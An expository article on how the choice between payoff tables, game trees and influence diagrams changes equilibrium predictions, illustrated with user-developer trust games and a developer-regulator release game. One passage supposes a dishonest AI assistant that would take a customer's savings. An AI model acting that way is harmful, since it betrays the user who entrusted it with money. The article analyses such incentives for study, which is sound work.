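# How the way a game is written down changes game-theoretic predictions about AI

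## Payoff tables, game trees and the example used throughout

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Antoine Cournot analysed competition between two firms this way in 1838, and the field took its modern shape in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Economists have since used it to design auctions of radio spectrum, and biologists to explain animal behaviour. Researchers now also apply it to AI, asking for instance whether a customer will trust a company's system, or whether the company will supply one that deserves trust. The analyst writes the situation down as a formal object, the game, and predicts the behaviour that would be stable if everybody pursued their own interests.

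The same situation can be written as a game in several ways. It can be a payoff table or a game tree, the developer can move before or after the user, and a company and its AI can count as one player or two. Some of these choices don't affect the prediction and others reverse it, and it is seldom clear from the situation alone which are which. Telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### Players, payoffs and the trust game

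A player is whoever or whatever makes choices in the game. Bonanno's open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015) mentions unthinking organisms in evolutionary biology, artificial agents in computer science and ordinary people in behavioural research. The mathematics therefore allows an analyst to make an AI system a player, and whether to do so is a modelling decision.

A payoff is a number for how much a player likes an outcome of the interaction. It need not be money. In their encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) describe it as reflecting how desirable an outcome is to the player "for whatever reason", and it takes the player's attitude to risk into account. The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change that player's preferences.

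Payoffs are also an assumption about the players, separate from the rules. Bonanno illustrates this with a British television show in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, they share it equally; if only one steals, that contestant takes everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. The conclusion that a rational contestant steals assumes that she cares only about her own winnings, but a fair-minded contestant may rank the even split highest. Bonanno calls the list of choices and results a game-frame, and calls it a game only once the players' preferences are added.

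The running example is a trust game. A user decides whether to trust a developer's AI system or refuse it, and the developer supplies either a safe system or an unsafe one. If the user refuses, both get 0. If the user trusts and the system is safe, the user gets 50 and the developer 10. If the user trusts and the system is unsafe, the user gets −100 and the developer 25. These are the outcome payoffs, meaning what each side gets from each possible ending, before anyone has specified an order of moves. The numbers come from Vojtěch Kovařík's story about a woman who wants a package delivered and a courier who may throw it away and keep the fee.

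Both sides prefer a trusted, safe system to no deal. But once the user has agreed, the developer gains an extra 15 by cutting corners.

### The game as a table

A payoff table, which game theorists also call the normal form or strategic form, has a row for each of one player's plans and a column for each of the other's. A plan (usually called a "strategy") specifies one choice for every point at which the player might have to move. In the trust game, each player has two plans. Each cell lists both players' payoffs, with the user's first.

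| | Developer: safe | Developer: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **User: trust** | 50, 10 | −100, 25 |
| **User: refuse** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The standard prediction from such a table is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player gains by changing only their own plan. If u₁ is player 1's payoff, the plans s₁\* and s₂\* form a Nash equilibrium when u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂\*) for every plan s₁ open to player 1, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles swapped.

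At trust and safe, the developer gets 25 instead of 10 by switching to unsafe. At trust and unsafe, the user gets 0 instead of −100 by refusing. At refuse and safe, the user gets 50 instead of 0 by trusting. Refuse and unsafe is the only cell where neither player gains by switching, because the user would lose 100 by trusting and the developer gets 0 either way.

Players may also randomise. Suppose the developer supplies a safe system with probability p. The user's average payoff from trusting is then 50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100, which is positive only if p exceeds 2/3. But if there is any chance that the user will trust, the developer does strictly better by always supplying an unsafe system, and a user who expects that will refuse. The game therefore has infinitely many Nash equilibria, one for each p from 0 to 2/3, but they all have the same outcome because the user always refuses.

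That pattern does not depend on these numbers. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a customer, Alice, who is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. Honest management would make $50,000, split evenly, while a dishonest assistant would take all her savings. In every Nash equilibrium of that game, Alice walks away and Bobble defects "with high probability". The probability need not be very high. Alice stands to gain $25,000 and lose $100,000, so a one-in-five chance of defection is enough to make walking away a best reply. In the trust game with the package-delivery payoffs, the corresponding figure is one in three.

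*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) gives a reason to expect real behaviour to be a Nash equilibrium. In its account, each role has a large population, and members of the different populations meet at random over and over, rarely the same pair twice. If behaviour settles down, everyone knows from experience what the other side does, and nobody has a reason to change. This might describe a market with many users and many developers, but it does not describe a single decision about a new kind of system, where the prediction has to rest on the players' reasoning about each other.

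### The same game as a tree

The table doesn't show the order of moves. Osborne points out that it can still represent events that unfold in sequence, provided each player chooses a complete plan once and for all at the start. A game tree, or extensive form, shows who moves when and what each player knows when they move. Here is the trust game as a tree, with the user moving first and the developer responding.

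```
The user chooses
├── refuse ............... user 0, developer 0
└── trust
    └── the developer chooses
        ├── safe ......... user 50, developer 10
        └── unsafe ....... user −100, developer 25
```

We can turn a tree into a table by listing each player's complete plans and following every combination to its end. The user has two plans, trust and refuse. The developer moves at only one point, so it also has two plans, safe if trusted and unsafe if trusted. If the user refuses, the developer never moves and both get 0. The four combinations reproduce the table above, with the same Nash equilibria, in which the user refuses.

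A tree allows a stricter test than Nash equilibrium, which is to work backwards from the last move. Once the user has trusted, the developer gets 10 from supplying a safe system and 25 from supplying an unsafe one, so it supplies the unsafe one. The user foresees this and refuses, since trusting would yield −100 and refusing yields 0. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that is also an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965. This tree has infinitely many Nash equilibria, but only one is subgame perfect. For example, a developer who plans to supply a safe system half the time is in a Nash equilibrium with a user who refuses, because the refusal keeps the plan from affecting the developer's payoff. That equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because the developer would not want to carry out the plan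 if the user did trust.

Osborne's argument for the stricter standard is based on what players learn from experience. A user who always refuses never learns what the developer would have supplied, so a false belief about it can last forever. Users who occasionally trust by mistake find out. Osborne concedes that the argument is weaker in longer games, where players reach some points in the tree only after several mistakes. In the trust game one mistake is enough, so the argument looks sound, but the user makes the same choice whether or not we accept it.

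The remaining piece of a tree is the information set, a group of points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Suppose the developer has to build its system before hearing whether the user has signed up. The analyst can still draw the user's choice first, but the developer's decision points after "trust" and "refuse" now belong to one information set, so the developer cannot plan different actions for the two. Osborne notes that the same options must also be available at both points, since otherwise the developer could tell from its options which point it had reached.

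This tree has the same payoff table as the earlier one, but it has three decision points and four endings instead of two and three. It has no self-contained part smaller than the whole, because any such part would split the developer's information set. Every Nash equilibrium in it therefore counts as subgame-perfect. Subgame perfection is a refinement, a rule that discards some Nash equilibria as unreasonable. The question of invariance is whether a refinement may treat two trees with the same payoff table differently.

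Information sets are also the easiest part of a tree to get wrong when working from a description in ordinary language. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, translate verbal descriptions of games into trees. Giving the models a few worked examples was not enough, and they had particular trouble with games in which a player lacks information about earlier moves. The researchers then had the model identify the information sets before building the whole tree, and added a step in which it corrected its own coding errors. With these changes, the best model got all 18 games in their own test set right. Those models are old now, but the difficulty is not peculiar to them, because a description usually makes clear who did what but often leaves out what each player knew when moving.

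### Three senses of "the same payoffs, another game"

People who say that two games have the same payoffs may mean quite different things, and the differences decide whether the prediction can move.

Two trees are called strategically equivalent when they have the same reduced payoff table, which is the payoff table after merging plans that give the same payoffs whatever the others do. Suppose the user first decides whether to open an account and then whether to hand over the task. The developer moves only after a handover, and refusal at either stage gives both sides 0. The user now has four complete plans, because a plan must cover the second stage even if the user stops at the first. Three of the four end in refusal and give both sides 0 whatever the developer does. Merging those three gives back the original two-by-two table, so the new tree is strategically equivalent to the original.

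Strategically equivalent trees have the same Nash equilibria, apart from the duplication of plans that have the same effect. This is because Nash equilibrium is defined only in terms of plans and payoffs, and the table lists all the plans and their payoffs. Osborne accordingly defines Nash equilibrium for trees just as for tables. An analyst who relies on Nash equilibrium alone can use whichever of these trees is convenient.

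A second possibility is that only the outcome payoffs are the same, while the order of moves or what the players observe differs. The available plans then change, and so does the table. Turocy and von Stengel give an example very close to the trust game, in which an internet provider chooses high or low quality and a customer chooses whether to buy. If the customer buys, high quality gives each of them 2, and low quality gives the provider 3 and the customer 0. If the customer does not buy, the customer gets 1 whatever the quality, and the provider gets 1 for low quality and 0 for high. If they choose simultaneously, low quality is better for the provider whatever the customer does, so the customer does not buy and each gets 1.

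The game changes if the provider chooses first, can't change its choice, and the customer sees that choice before deciding. The possible outcomes and their payoffs stay the same, but the customer now has four plans instead of two, including "buy if the quality is high, otherwise don't", so the table grows from four cells to eight. The larger table has a new Nash equilibrium in which the provider offers high quality, the customer buys, and each gets 2. The old outcome is still a Nash equilibrium, in which the customer plans not to buy at any quality, but subgame perfection rules it out. The trust game changes in much the same way if the developer moves first and the user can see what it has built.

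When the provider moves first in public, the customer can make different plans, but the payoffs stay the same. Turocy and von Stengel also consider a contract that does change the payoffs. It lets the customer cancel if the service turns out to be poor, which cuts the provider's payoff from selling low quality from 3 to 1. This changes what the provider wants to do, so it also creates an equilibrium with high quality and a sale, even when both sides choose simultaneously.

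Finally, two games can describe the same situation but differ in who the players are or what they remember. Suppose a system is certain to be safe, and the user's firm can trust it only if two departments approve. If the firm is a single player, it approves and gets 50. If the departments are separate players who each receive the firm's payoff, everyone's interests are the same as before, but there is a second Nash equilibrium in which both departments withhold approval and get 0, because neither can get 50 by approving alone.

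Splitting a player can also be harmless. In games with private information, Osborne treats a player as a separate player for each signal they could receive. This doesn't cause problems because each version's payoff is unaffected by what the others would have done. The two departments do affect each other's payoffs, which makes the extra equilibrium possible.

A game tree represents a player's memory through its information sets. Deng and colleagues note that these can cover a player's ignorance of its own past moves as well as those of others. An AI system that handles two requests and cannot tell which one it is facing cannot plan to behave well on the first and badly on the second. With a record of the first request it could, so any equilibrium that relies on such a plan exists only if the system has that record.

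## Different trees with the same payoff table

Strategically equivalent trees have the same Nash equilibria, but subgame perfection and stricter refinements can select different equilibria in each tree. A small game between an AI developer and a regulator shows how.

### The release game

A developer can withhold a new model, release it with safeguards, or release it without them. The regulator sees whether the developer has released the model but not whether the model has safeguards, and it either accepts or restricts the model. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

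| | Regulator: accept | Regulator: restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: withhold** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Developer: release with safeguards** | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Developer: release without safeguards** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the developer releases at all, it does better with safeguards. It gets 3 instead of 1 if the regulator accepts, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator restricts. The regulator prefers to accept a model with safeguards and restrict one without them.

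In one Nash equilibrium the developer releases with safeguards, the regulator accepts, and each gets 3. In the others the developer withholds because it expects a restriction. If the regulator restricts with probability r, releasing with safeguards gives the developer 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r on average, which is no more than the 2 it gets from withholding when r is at least 1/2. When the developer withholds, the regulator never has to act, so it gets 2 whatever it planned to do. Both sides prefer the equilibrium with a release, so it matters whether a refinement rejects "withhold, restrict".

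An analyst could draw the developer's decision as a single three-way choice. Call this the one-step tree.

```
The developer chooses
├── withhold ..................... 2, 2
├── release with safeguards
│   └── the regulator: accept (3, 3) or restrict (1, 0)
└── release without safeguards
    └── the regulator: accept (1, 0) or restrict (0, 1)
```

Or the developer could first decide whether to release, and then whether to include safeguards. Call this the two-step tree.

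```
The developer chooses
├── withhold ..................... 2, 2
└── release
    └── the developer chooses
        ├── safeguards
        │   └── the regulator: accept (3, 3) or restrict (1, 0)
        └── no safeguards
            └── the regulator: accept (1, 0) or restrict (0, 1)
```

In both trees the regulator's two decision points form one information set. Presumably nobody at the company would care whether the board votes once on three options or votes on two items in a row on the same afternoon.

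### Redrawing a tree without changing its table

Thompson's 1952 paper *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* describes four simple transformations that preserve a game tree's reduced payoff table. Together, they can turn any tree into any other with the same reduced table.

Merging successive moves turns the two-step tree into the one-step tree. We move the developer's later options (safeguards, no safeguards) back to the earlier decision point and delete the action that led there (release), which leaves withhold, safeguards and no safeguards. This is legitimate only if the developer learns nothing in between. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) gives the exact condition that, on reaching the later information set, the player has learned only that they chose the action leading to it. If the regulator made an announcement after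 the release and before the safeguards decision, the developer could make its safeguards depend on the announcement, and a single three-way choice would leave those plans out. The merge must also not let any other player see more than before.

Swapping the order of moves is legitimate when the later mover does not see the earlier move. In the two-step tree, we could put the regulator's decision right after the release and the safeguards decision below it, as long as the developer doesn't learn what the regulator decided, because the same plans would still lead to the same endings. If the developer did see the regulator's decision, the table would change, and the equilibria might too.

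Thompson's third transformation adds a move that makes no difference. Suppose the regulator has to submit a sealed decision before it hears whether there has been a release. If the developer withholds, nobody opens the envelope and both sides get 2. The regulator now makes a choice on every path through the tree, but the payoff table stays the same.

The remaining transformation, inflation and deflation, alters what players remember about their own moves. A player who chooses left or right and then up or down has four plans in the reduced table, whether or not they remember the first choice when making the second, because a complete plan settles both in advance. But a player who made the first choice by tossing a coin, and has forgotten how it landed, cannot match the second choice to the first. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that this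 transformation changes the strategic features of a game. They show that it is unnecessary if players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they knew and did, because merging, swapping and a modified way of adding pointless moves are then enough to reduce any finite tree to its reduced table.

Battigalli and colleagues leave out payoffs. They call two trees behaviourally equivalent if, after merging plans that always lead to the same endings, both trees give the same table of endings, up to relabelling. They prove that two finite trees with perfect recall and no chance moves are behaviourally equivalent if and only if a finite chain of merges, swaps and their reverses turns one into the other. Swaps here include drawing two unobserved moves as one simultaneous move. Each tree has a unique smallest version, so we can compare two trees by shrinking both and checking whether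 the results match.

This standard is stricter than having the same payoff table. The one-step and two-step trees meet it, since they have the same five endings. The tree with the sealed decision does not, because it has six endings. It treats "withhold, accept" and "withhold, restrict" as separate endings, even though their payoffs are the same. Battigalli and colleagues also warn that even a harmless swap may not seem harmless to the players, since only the player who moves first can worry about spies.

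### What the refinements predict

In the one-step tree, the regulator's information set leaves no smaller self-contained part, so "withhold, restrict" is subgame perfect.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a stricter test, sequential equilibrium, in 1982. A sequential equilibrium consists of the players' plans, together with beliefs that assign a probability to each point in every information set. Each player's choice must be best given those beliefs and the others' plans, even at information sets that play never reaches. The beliefs must also be consistent, which means that some sequence of strategies gives every action positive probability and approaches the players' plans, while the beliefs calculated from those strategies approach the stated beliefs.

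Let q be the probability the regulator assigns to "no safeguards" after seeing a release. Accepting gives it 3(1 − q) on average and restricting gives it q, so restricting is a best choice when q is at least 3/4. A belief of q = 3/4 also satisfies consistency. Suppose the developer withholds with probability 1 − 4ε, releases with safeguards with probability ε and releases without them with probability 3ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the probability of withholding approaches 1, while q stays at 3/4. So "withhold, restrict" is a sequential equilibrium of the one-step tree, supported by the belief that a surprise release probably lacks safeguards.

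In the two-step tree, the choices after "release" form a self-contained two-by-two game. Safeguards are better for the developer whatever the regulator does, so the only equilibrium of this game is safeguards and acceptance. This gives the developer 3, compared with 2 from withholding, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium the developer releases with safeguards and the regulator accepts. The developer doesn't withhold in any sequential equilibrium either, because every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect.

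Adding the sealed decision to the two-step tree brings back the rejected equilibrium. The regulator's information set now also contains the point after "withhold", so the part after "release" is no longer self-contained. Since the regulator always moves, its beliefs must match what the developer does. If the developer is certain to withhold, the regulator is certain that nobody will open the envelope, so restricting is as good as accepting.

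| Tree | Is "withhold, restrict" subgame perfect? | Is it sequential? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | Yes | Yes, if q is at least 3/4 |
| Two-step | No | No |
| Two-step with a sealed decision | Yes | Yes |

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, show the same reversal between one-step and two-step trees in a game with slightly different payoffs. They add that the predictions of perfect equilibrium also differ between the two trees. Selten proposed this concept in 1975, and it requires plans to remain best when players make rare mistakes. If an analyst reports that a release game "has a sequential equilibrium in which the developer withholds", that result may depend on which tree the analyst drew.

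### The case for invariance

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing and listed three conditions that seem necessary. Backwards induction requires the prediction to make sense from every point in the tree onwards. Iterated dominance requires the prediction to hold after removing any plan for which another plan is at least as good in every case and better in some. Invariance requires the prediction to depend only on the reduced payoff table.

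The argument for invariance is that a player can plan ahead. Hillas and Kohlberg imagine a player who must decide in advance what to do throughout the game. This player can consider beforehand everything that would matter at each later point, and these considerations affect the player's incentives just as they would during play. If the developer would include safeguards once it had decided to release, it can work that out before deciding. It has the same things to work out whether the analyst draws one decision or two.

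Invariance does more than stop refinements from contradicting each other. Kohlberg and Mertens discuss a game in which player 1 can stay out, or enter and then choose up or down while player 2 chooses left or right.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stay out** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Player 1: enter, up** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: enter, down** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

If player 1 expects "down, right" after entering, staying out is best, and the result is subgame perfect. But it is rather odd, because a player who gives up a sure 2 would hardly plan to play down, which yields at most 1. Player 2 should therefore conclude that player 1 plans to play up, and choose left. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

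Hillas and Kohlberg reach the same conclusion by working backwards in a strategically equivalent tree. After entering, player 1 gets an extra option, a lottery that gives the payoffs of staying out with probability 3/4 and otherwise plays up. Player 1 could already produce this mixture by randomising, so the option is redundant. If player 2 chooses left, the lottery gives 2.5 to player 1 and 4 to player 2. If player 2 chooses right, it gives 1.5 and 3.75. The lottery is better for player 1 than down whatever player 2 chooses, and player 2 prefers left against both the lottery and up. The only equilibrium after entry is now "up, left", so player 1 enters. In every example Hillas and Kohlberg examined, backwards induction and invariance together gave the results of forward induction.

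The notion of equivalence in this example is broader than Thompson's because it also treats a plan as redundant if it duplicates a mixture of other plans. Under this notion, no single equilibrium can satisfy both backwards induction and invariance. In another of Kohlberg and Mertens's games, player 1 can take a sure payoff of 1 or go on to a guessing game for stakes of 2, and the redundant option is a lottery that gives the sure payoff with probability α. The reduced table is the same for every α, but the only sequential equilibrium changes with α. In that equilibrium, player 2 plans to choose left with probability (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α), which is 5/12 when α is 1/2 and approaches 1/2 as α shrinks to zero. Player 1 takes the sure payoff each time, so the equilibria differ only in what player 2 would have done.

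Kohlberg and Mertens therefore made the solution a set of equilibria. They call a closed set strategically stable if every small perturbation of the players' plans leaves some equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. They prove that every game has such a set and that it is a single point in all but exceptional games. Sequential equilibrium requires only that some pattern of small mistakes support the prediction, whereas stability requires an equilibrium near the set for every such pattern. In the release game, if the developer is equally likely to release by mistake with and without safeguards, the regulator strictly prefers to accept, so no equilibrium remains near "withhold, restrict". The stable prediction is that the developer releases with safeguards and the regulator accepts.

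The original definition also had defects. Hillas and Kohlberg cite an example by Faruk Gul in which a stable set does not give the outcome of the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and they prefer a later reformulation by Mertens. They claim that invariance applies to which predictions are self-enforcing, but not that the strategies people actually play must satisfy it. So experiments in which people behave differently in equivalent trees don't refute invariance, though they do make it less useful for forecasting.

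### Rejecting an equilibrium from the table alone

Proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, is defined without a tree. Players may make any mistake, but worse mistakes must be much rarer. In an ε-proper equilibrium, every plan has positive probability, and each player uses a plan with at most ε times the probability of any plan that is strictly better for that player. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε shrinks to zero.

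The developer withholds with probability w, releases with safeguards with probability s, and releases without them with probability n. Releasing without safeguards is always strictly worse than releasing with them, so n ≤ εs. The regulator's average payoff is 2w + 3s from accepting and 2w + n from restricting. Accepting is better by 3s − n, which is at least (3 − ε)s and therefore positive. Restricting is therefore a mistake, and the regulator does it with a probability r of at most ε. The developer gets 3 − 2r from releasing with safeguards, which exceeds the 2 it gets from withholding, so withholding becomes a rare mistake too. As ε goes to zero, only "release with safeguards, accept" remains.

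"Withhold, restrict" requires the regulator to believe that a release without safeguards is at least three times as likely as a release with them. Proper equilibrium rules out this belief because a release without safeguards is the worse mistake for the developer, and worse mistakes must be much less likely. In the two-step tree, the developer's separate decision about safeguards also rules it out.

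Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table is quasi-perfect in every tree with that table. Quasi-perfect equilibrium requires players to allow for small mistakes by others but not for their own future mistakes. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, so an analyst who finds a proper equilibrium has a prediction that is sequential in every tree with that table. Kohlberg and Mertens proved this result for sequential equilibrium directly.

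An equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every tree with a given payoff table need not be proper. Hillas and Kohlberg conjectured in an earlier draft that it must be, then found a counterexample. Proper equilibrium can require one mistake, Y, to be much rarer than both W and X. A tree ranks mistakes only through the order in which a player narrows down the options. If the player first decides whether to choose W, and only then chooses between X and Y, W can have probability ε² and Y probability ε, so Y is more common than W even though it is the worse mistake. Other ways of arranging the choice fail similarly. Quasi-perfection in every tree does imply properness if we fix the whole sequence of mistakes in advance, and not just the equilibrium it approaches.

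Proper equilibrium is not fully invariant either. Thompson's redrawings leave the set of proper equilibria unchanged, but the broader ones that Kohlberg and Mertens allow, such as adding a redundant lottery like the one in the entry game, can change it.

A more practical worry is that the regulator may have reason to doubt the payoffs after a surprise. If it expected the developer to withhold and the developer released, it might conclude that the developer made a slip, or that it had misjudged the developer, for whom safeguards may be far more expensive than the model assumes. Hillas and Kohlberg report that Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine, and separately Philip Reny, studied what happens if players may take a surprise as evidence that they misjudged another player's payoffs. Every equilibrium that survives some pattern of small mistakes in the table is then self-enforcing. "Withhold,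 restrict" is one of these, because neither plan is dominated. The case against it therefore depends on the regulator being more confident about the developer's payoffs than about its behaviour, which is a strong assumption to make about a company building a new kind of system.

### Does the table lose information?

Quesada (2001), in *The normal form is not sufficient*, opposes the sufficiency principle, which holds that the payoff table contains everything needed to solve a tree. The traditional defence of the principle goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Selten also thought that moving from tree to table discards information. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate his position with a game in which player 1 can take 5 or enter a further game whose equilibria give player 1 a payoff of 8, 7 or 6. By backwards induction in the tree, player 1 should enter. In the table no plan dominates any other,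 so eliminating dominated plans cannot rule out taking the 5. On Selten's view these are different games, and taking the 5 might be self-enforcing if the players actually chose complete plans simultaneously.

One reply is that a table can be analysed with tools other than dominance. Every proper equilibrium is sequential in every tree with that table, and no sequential equilibrium of this tree has player 1 take the 5, so no proper equilibrium does either. *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, by Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, goes further and recovers parts of the tree from the table. It identifies a property of information sets and subgames, called strategic independence, that the reduced table preserves, and uses it to define information sets and subgames without a tree. In the release game, for example, the regulator gets 2 from the "withhold" row whatever it does, so it can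 choose as if it knew there had been a release. The four cells below that row then behave like a self-contained game, even if the analyst started from the one-step tree.

Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, give another argument for sufficiency. They consider players who avoid dominated plans, know that the others avoid them, and so on. For finite trees with perfect recall, they define a version of this reasoning that applies to the tree and prove that it leaves exactly the same strategies as the reasoning on the table. On the release table, releasing without safeguards is eliminated first, then restricting, then withholding.

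Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, raise a different problem by filling the table's cells with endings instead of payoffs. In their example, player 1 can stop or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop or continue, and if player 2 continues, player 1 chooses between two final endings. The reduced table has three plans for player 1, two for player 2 and four endings. No tree produces exactly that table without merging plans. In such a tree, each player would move at only one point, because player 1 has only three plans and player 2 only two. If player 1 moved first, two of player 1's options would have to lead to endings that player 2 cannot affect, but only one plan in the table does. If player 2 moved first, one of player 2's options would have to end the game by itself, and neither does. To reconstruct the original tree, the analyst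 needs a record of how plans were merged.

This loss matters only for some purposes. Two cells in a payoff table can have the same payoffs because they represent the same ending in the tree, or by coincidence, and the table doesn't show which. An analyst who varies the payoffs to test a prediction needs to know which is true. In the release game, both cells in the "withhold" row represent one ending, so their payoffs should change together. If the analyst instead raises the regulator's payoff to 2.01 for "withhold, restrict" but leaves it at 2 for "withhold, accept", each side strictly prefers its plan at "withhold, restrict", given the other's plan. That equilibrium then survives every refinement discussed here.

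*On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* makes a related argument about learning and evolution. In an arbitrary table, small changes in payoffs almost never alter the general pattern of how players adjust their behaviour over time. Tables that come from trees are different because they contain built-in ties. While the developer withholds, the regulator gets the same payoff from accepting as from restricting, so its experience doesn't push it towards either. The planning argument for invariance is weak here because it assumes a player who thinks through every contingency, including ones that never arise.

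A tree may also help players find the solution, which matters if they are people or programs with limited ability to reason. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, show that for games solvable by eliminating dominated plans, the elimination is equivalent to working backwards through some tree. The tree can therefore guide the calculation without changing the answer.

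In *Transformations of Games*, Perea considers invariance desirable if one believes that the transformation preserves the game's strategic features. This is probably the right test. If a well-informed company decides on release and safeguards in one afternoon, it is hard to see what splitting the decision would change. The case for invariance is weaker if different teams make the two decisions months apart, or if the regulator bases its expectations on past releases. The model should include such facts as extra players or information, because the number of steps in the tree represents them poorly.

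### Influence diagrams

Some analysts draw a game as a multi-agent influence diagram instead of a tree. These diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced, have a node for each decision, chance event and payoff, with arrows between them. An arrow into a decision means that the player sees the variable at the arrow's start before choosing. An arrow into a payoff or chance event means that its value depends on that variable. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) defined subgames for these diagrams and showed that a diagram can have more subgames than the corresponding tree.

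A simpler release game has no safeguards. Demand for the model is high or low with equal probability, and only the developer sees which. If the developer withholds the model, both sides get 2. If the developer releases it and the regulator accepts, the regulator gets 3 and the developer gets 5 when demand is high or 3 when it is low. If the developer releases it and the regulator restricts it, the developer gets 1 and the regulator gets 0, so restricting leaves the regulator 3 worse off than accepting. Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the regulator plans to restrict and the developer always withholds.

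The regulator can't tell a release under high demand from a release under low demand, so its information set spans both branches of the tree. No smaller part of the tree is self-contained, so the empty threat counts as subgame perfect. If the analyst had left out demand, which doesn't matter to the regulator, subgame perfection would have rejected the threat.

In the diagram, demand has arrows to the developer's decision and to the developer's payoff, but none to the regulator's payoff. The regulator's payoff depends only on its own choice and on the release decision, which the regulator sees. The analyst can therefore solve the regulator's decision separately. The solution is to accept, so the threat is not subgame perfect in the diagram.

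The general test imagines a dial that controls how some variable comes about. The variable is relevant to a decision if the player could still learn something about later payoffs from the dial's setting, given what the player sees and chooses at that decision. Here, once the regulator has seen the release, it would learn nothing more about its own payoff from the setting of the dial on demand. A subgame is a set of nodes that contains everything relevant to the decisions in it and every node on a directed path between its members. Hammond and colleagues give an example with four proper subgames in the diagram and none in the tree.

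They prove that converting between the tree and the diagram preserves Nash equilibria, and that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram corresponds to one in the tree. But the tree can have subgame-perfect equilibria with no counterpart in the diagram, such as the one that relies on the regulator's threat. Sequential equilibrium would also rule out that threat in the tree, since accepting is better for the regulator whatever it believes about demand. The diagram lets subgame perfection rule out the threat without assigning beliefs, and it can also be exponentially smaller than the tree and faster to solve.

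An analyst who uses a diagram still has to choose how to divide up the decisions. Suppose one node in the original release game represents the three-way choice between withholding, releasing with safeguards and releasing without them. The developer's and regulator's decisions are then relevant to each other, so the analyst cannot solve either separately, and "withhold, restrict" remains subgame perfect. If release and safeguards have separate nodes, the part of the game after release becomes a subgame, and "withhold, restrict" is no longer subgame perfect. The two trees differed in the same way.

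The arrows in these diagrams represent information and statistical dependence. In a causal game they also represent cause and effect, so an analyst can work out the effect of an intervention, such as making safeguards compulsory. Hammond and colleagues proposed this causal reading as the next step in studying incentives among several agents. The effect of an intervention depends on when the players learn about it. If the regulator knows that safeguards are compulsory, it can plan to accept every release, and a developer who expects this will release. If the rule takes effect only after both sides have fixed their plans, a developer who planned to withhold still withholds.

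## Who moves first and who sees the move

In the trust game, the user refuses because the developer would gain an extra 15 by supplying an unsafe system once it had the user's trust. Now suppose the developer builds its system first, in full view of the user, and cannot change it afterwards. The payoffs for each outcome stay the same, with the user's listed first.

```
The developer chooses
├── safe
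│   └── the user: trust (50, 10) or refuse (0, 0)
└── unsafe
    └── the user: trust (−100, 25) or refuse (0, 0)
```

We can solve the game by working backwards from the user's choice. The user trusts a safe system, which yields 50 instead of 0, and refuses an unsafe one, because trusting it would yield −100. The developer therefore gets 10 for building a safe system and 0 for building an unsafe one. It builds a safe one, so the prediction changes from refusal to trust.

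The user now has four plans instead of two.

| | Always trust | Trust only if safe | Trust only if unsafe | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer: safe** | 50, 10 | 50, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer: unsafe** | −100, 25 | 0, 0 | −100, 25 | 0, 0 |

As in the internet provider's game, the old outcome is still a Nash equilibrium but is not subgame perfect. The reason here is that a user who sees that the system is safe would lose 50 by refusing it.

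### Commitment

The developer gains here by giving up the option of cutting corners after winning the user's trust. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which one firm sets its output before the other. The first mover is called the leader and the second the follower. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower chooses a best reply to the leader's move, and the leader chooses with that reply in mind.

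For an early move to work as a commitment, it must be irreversible and the other side must reliably learn of it, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960. If the developer builds first but the user can't see the result, the user's two decision points form one information set, so the game is equivalent to the original table and the user refuses. If the user inspects the system on Monday and the developer can replace it on Tuesday, the developer has the last move again and the user should refuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers and updates it at will is in this second situation unless something else prevents it from changing the model.

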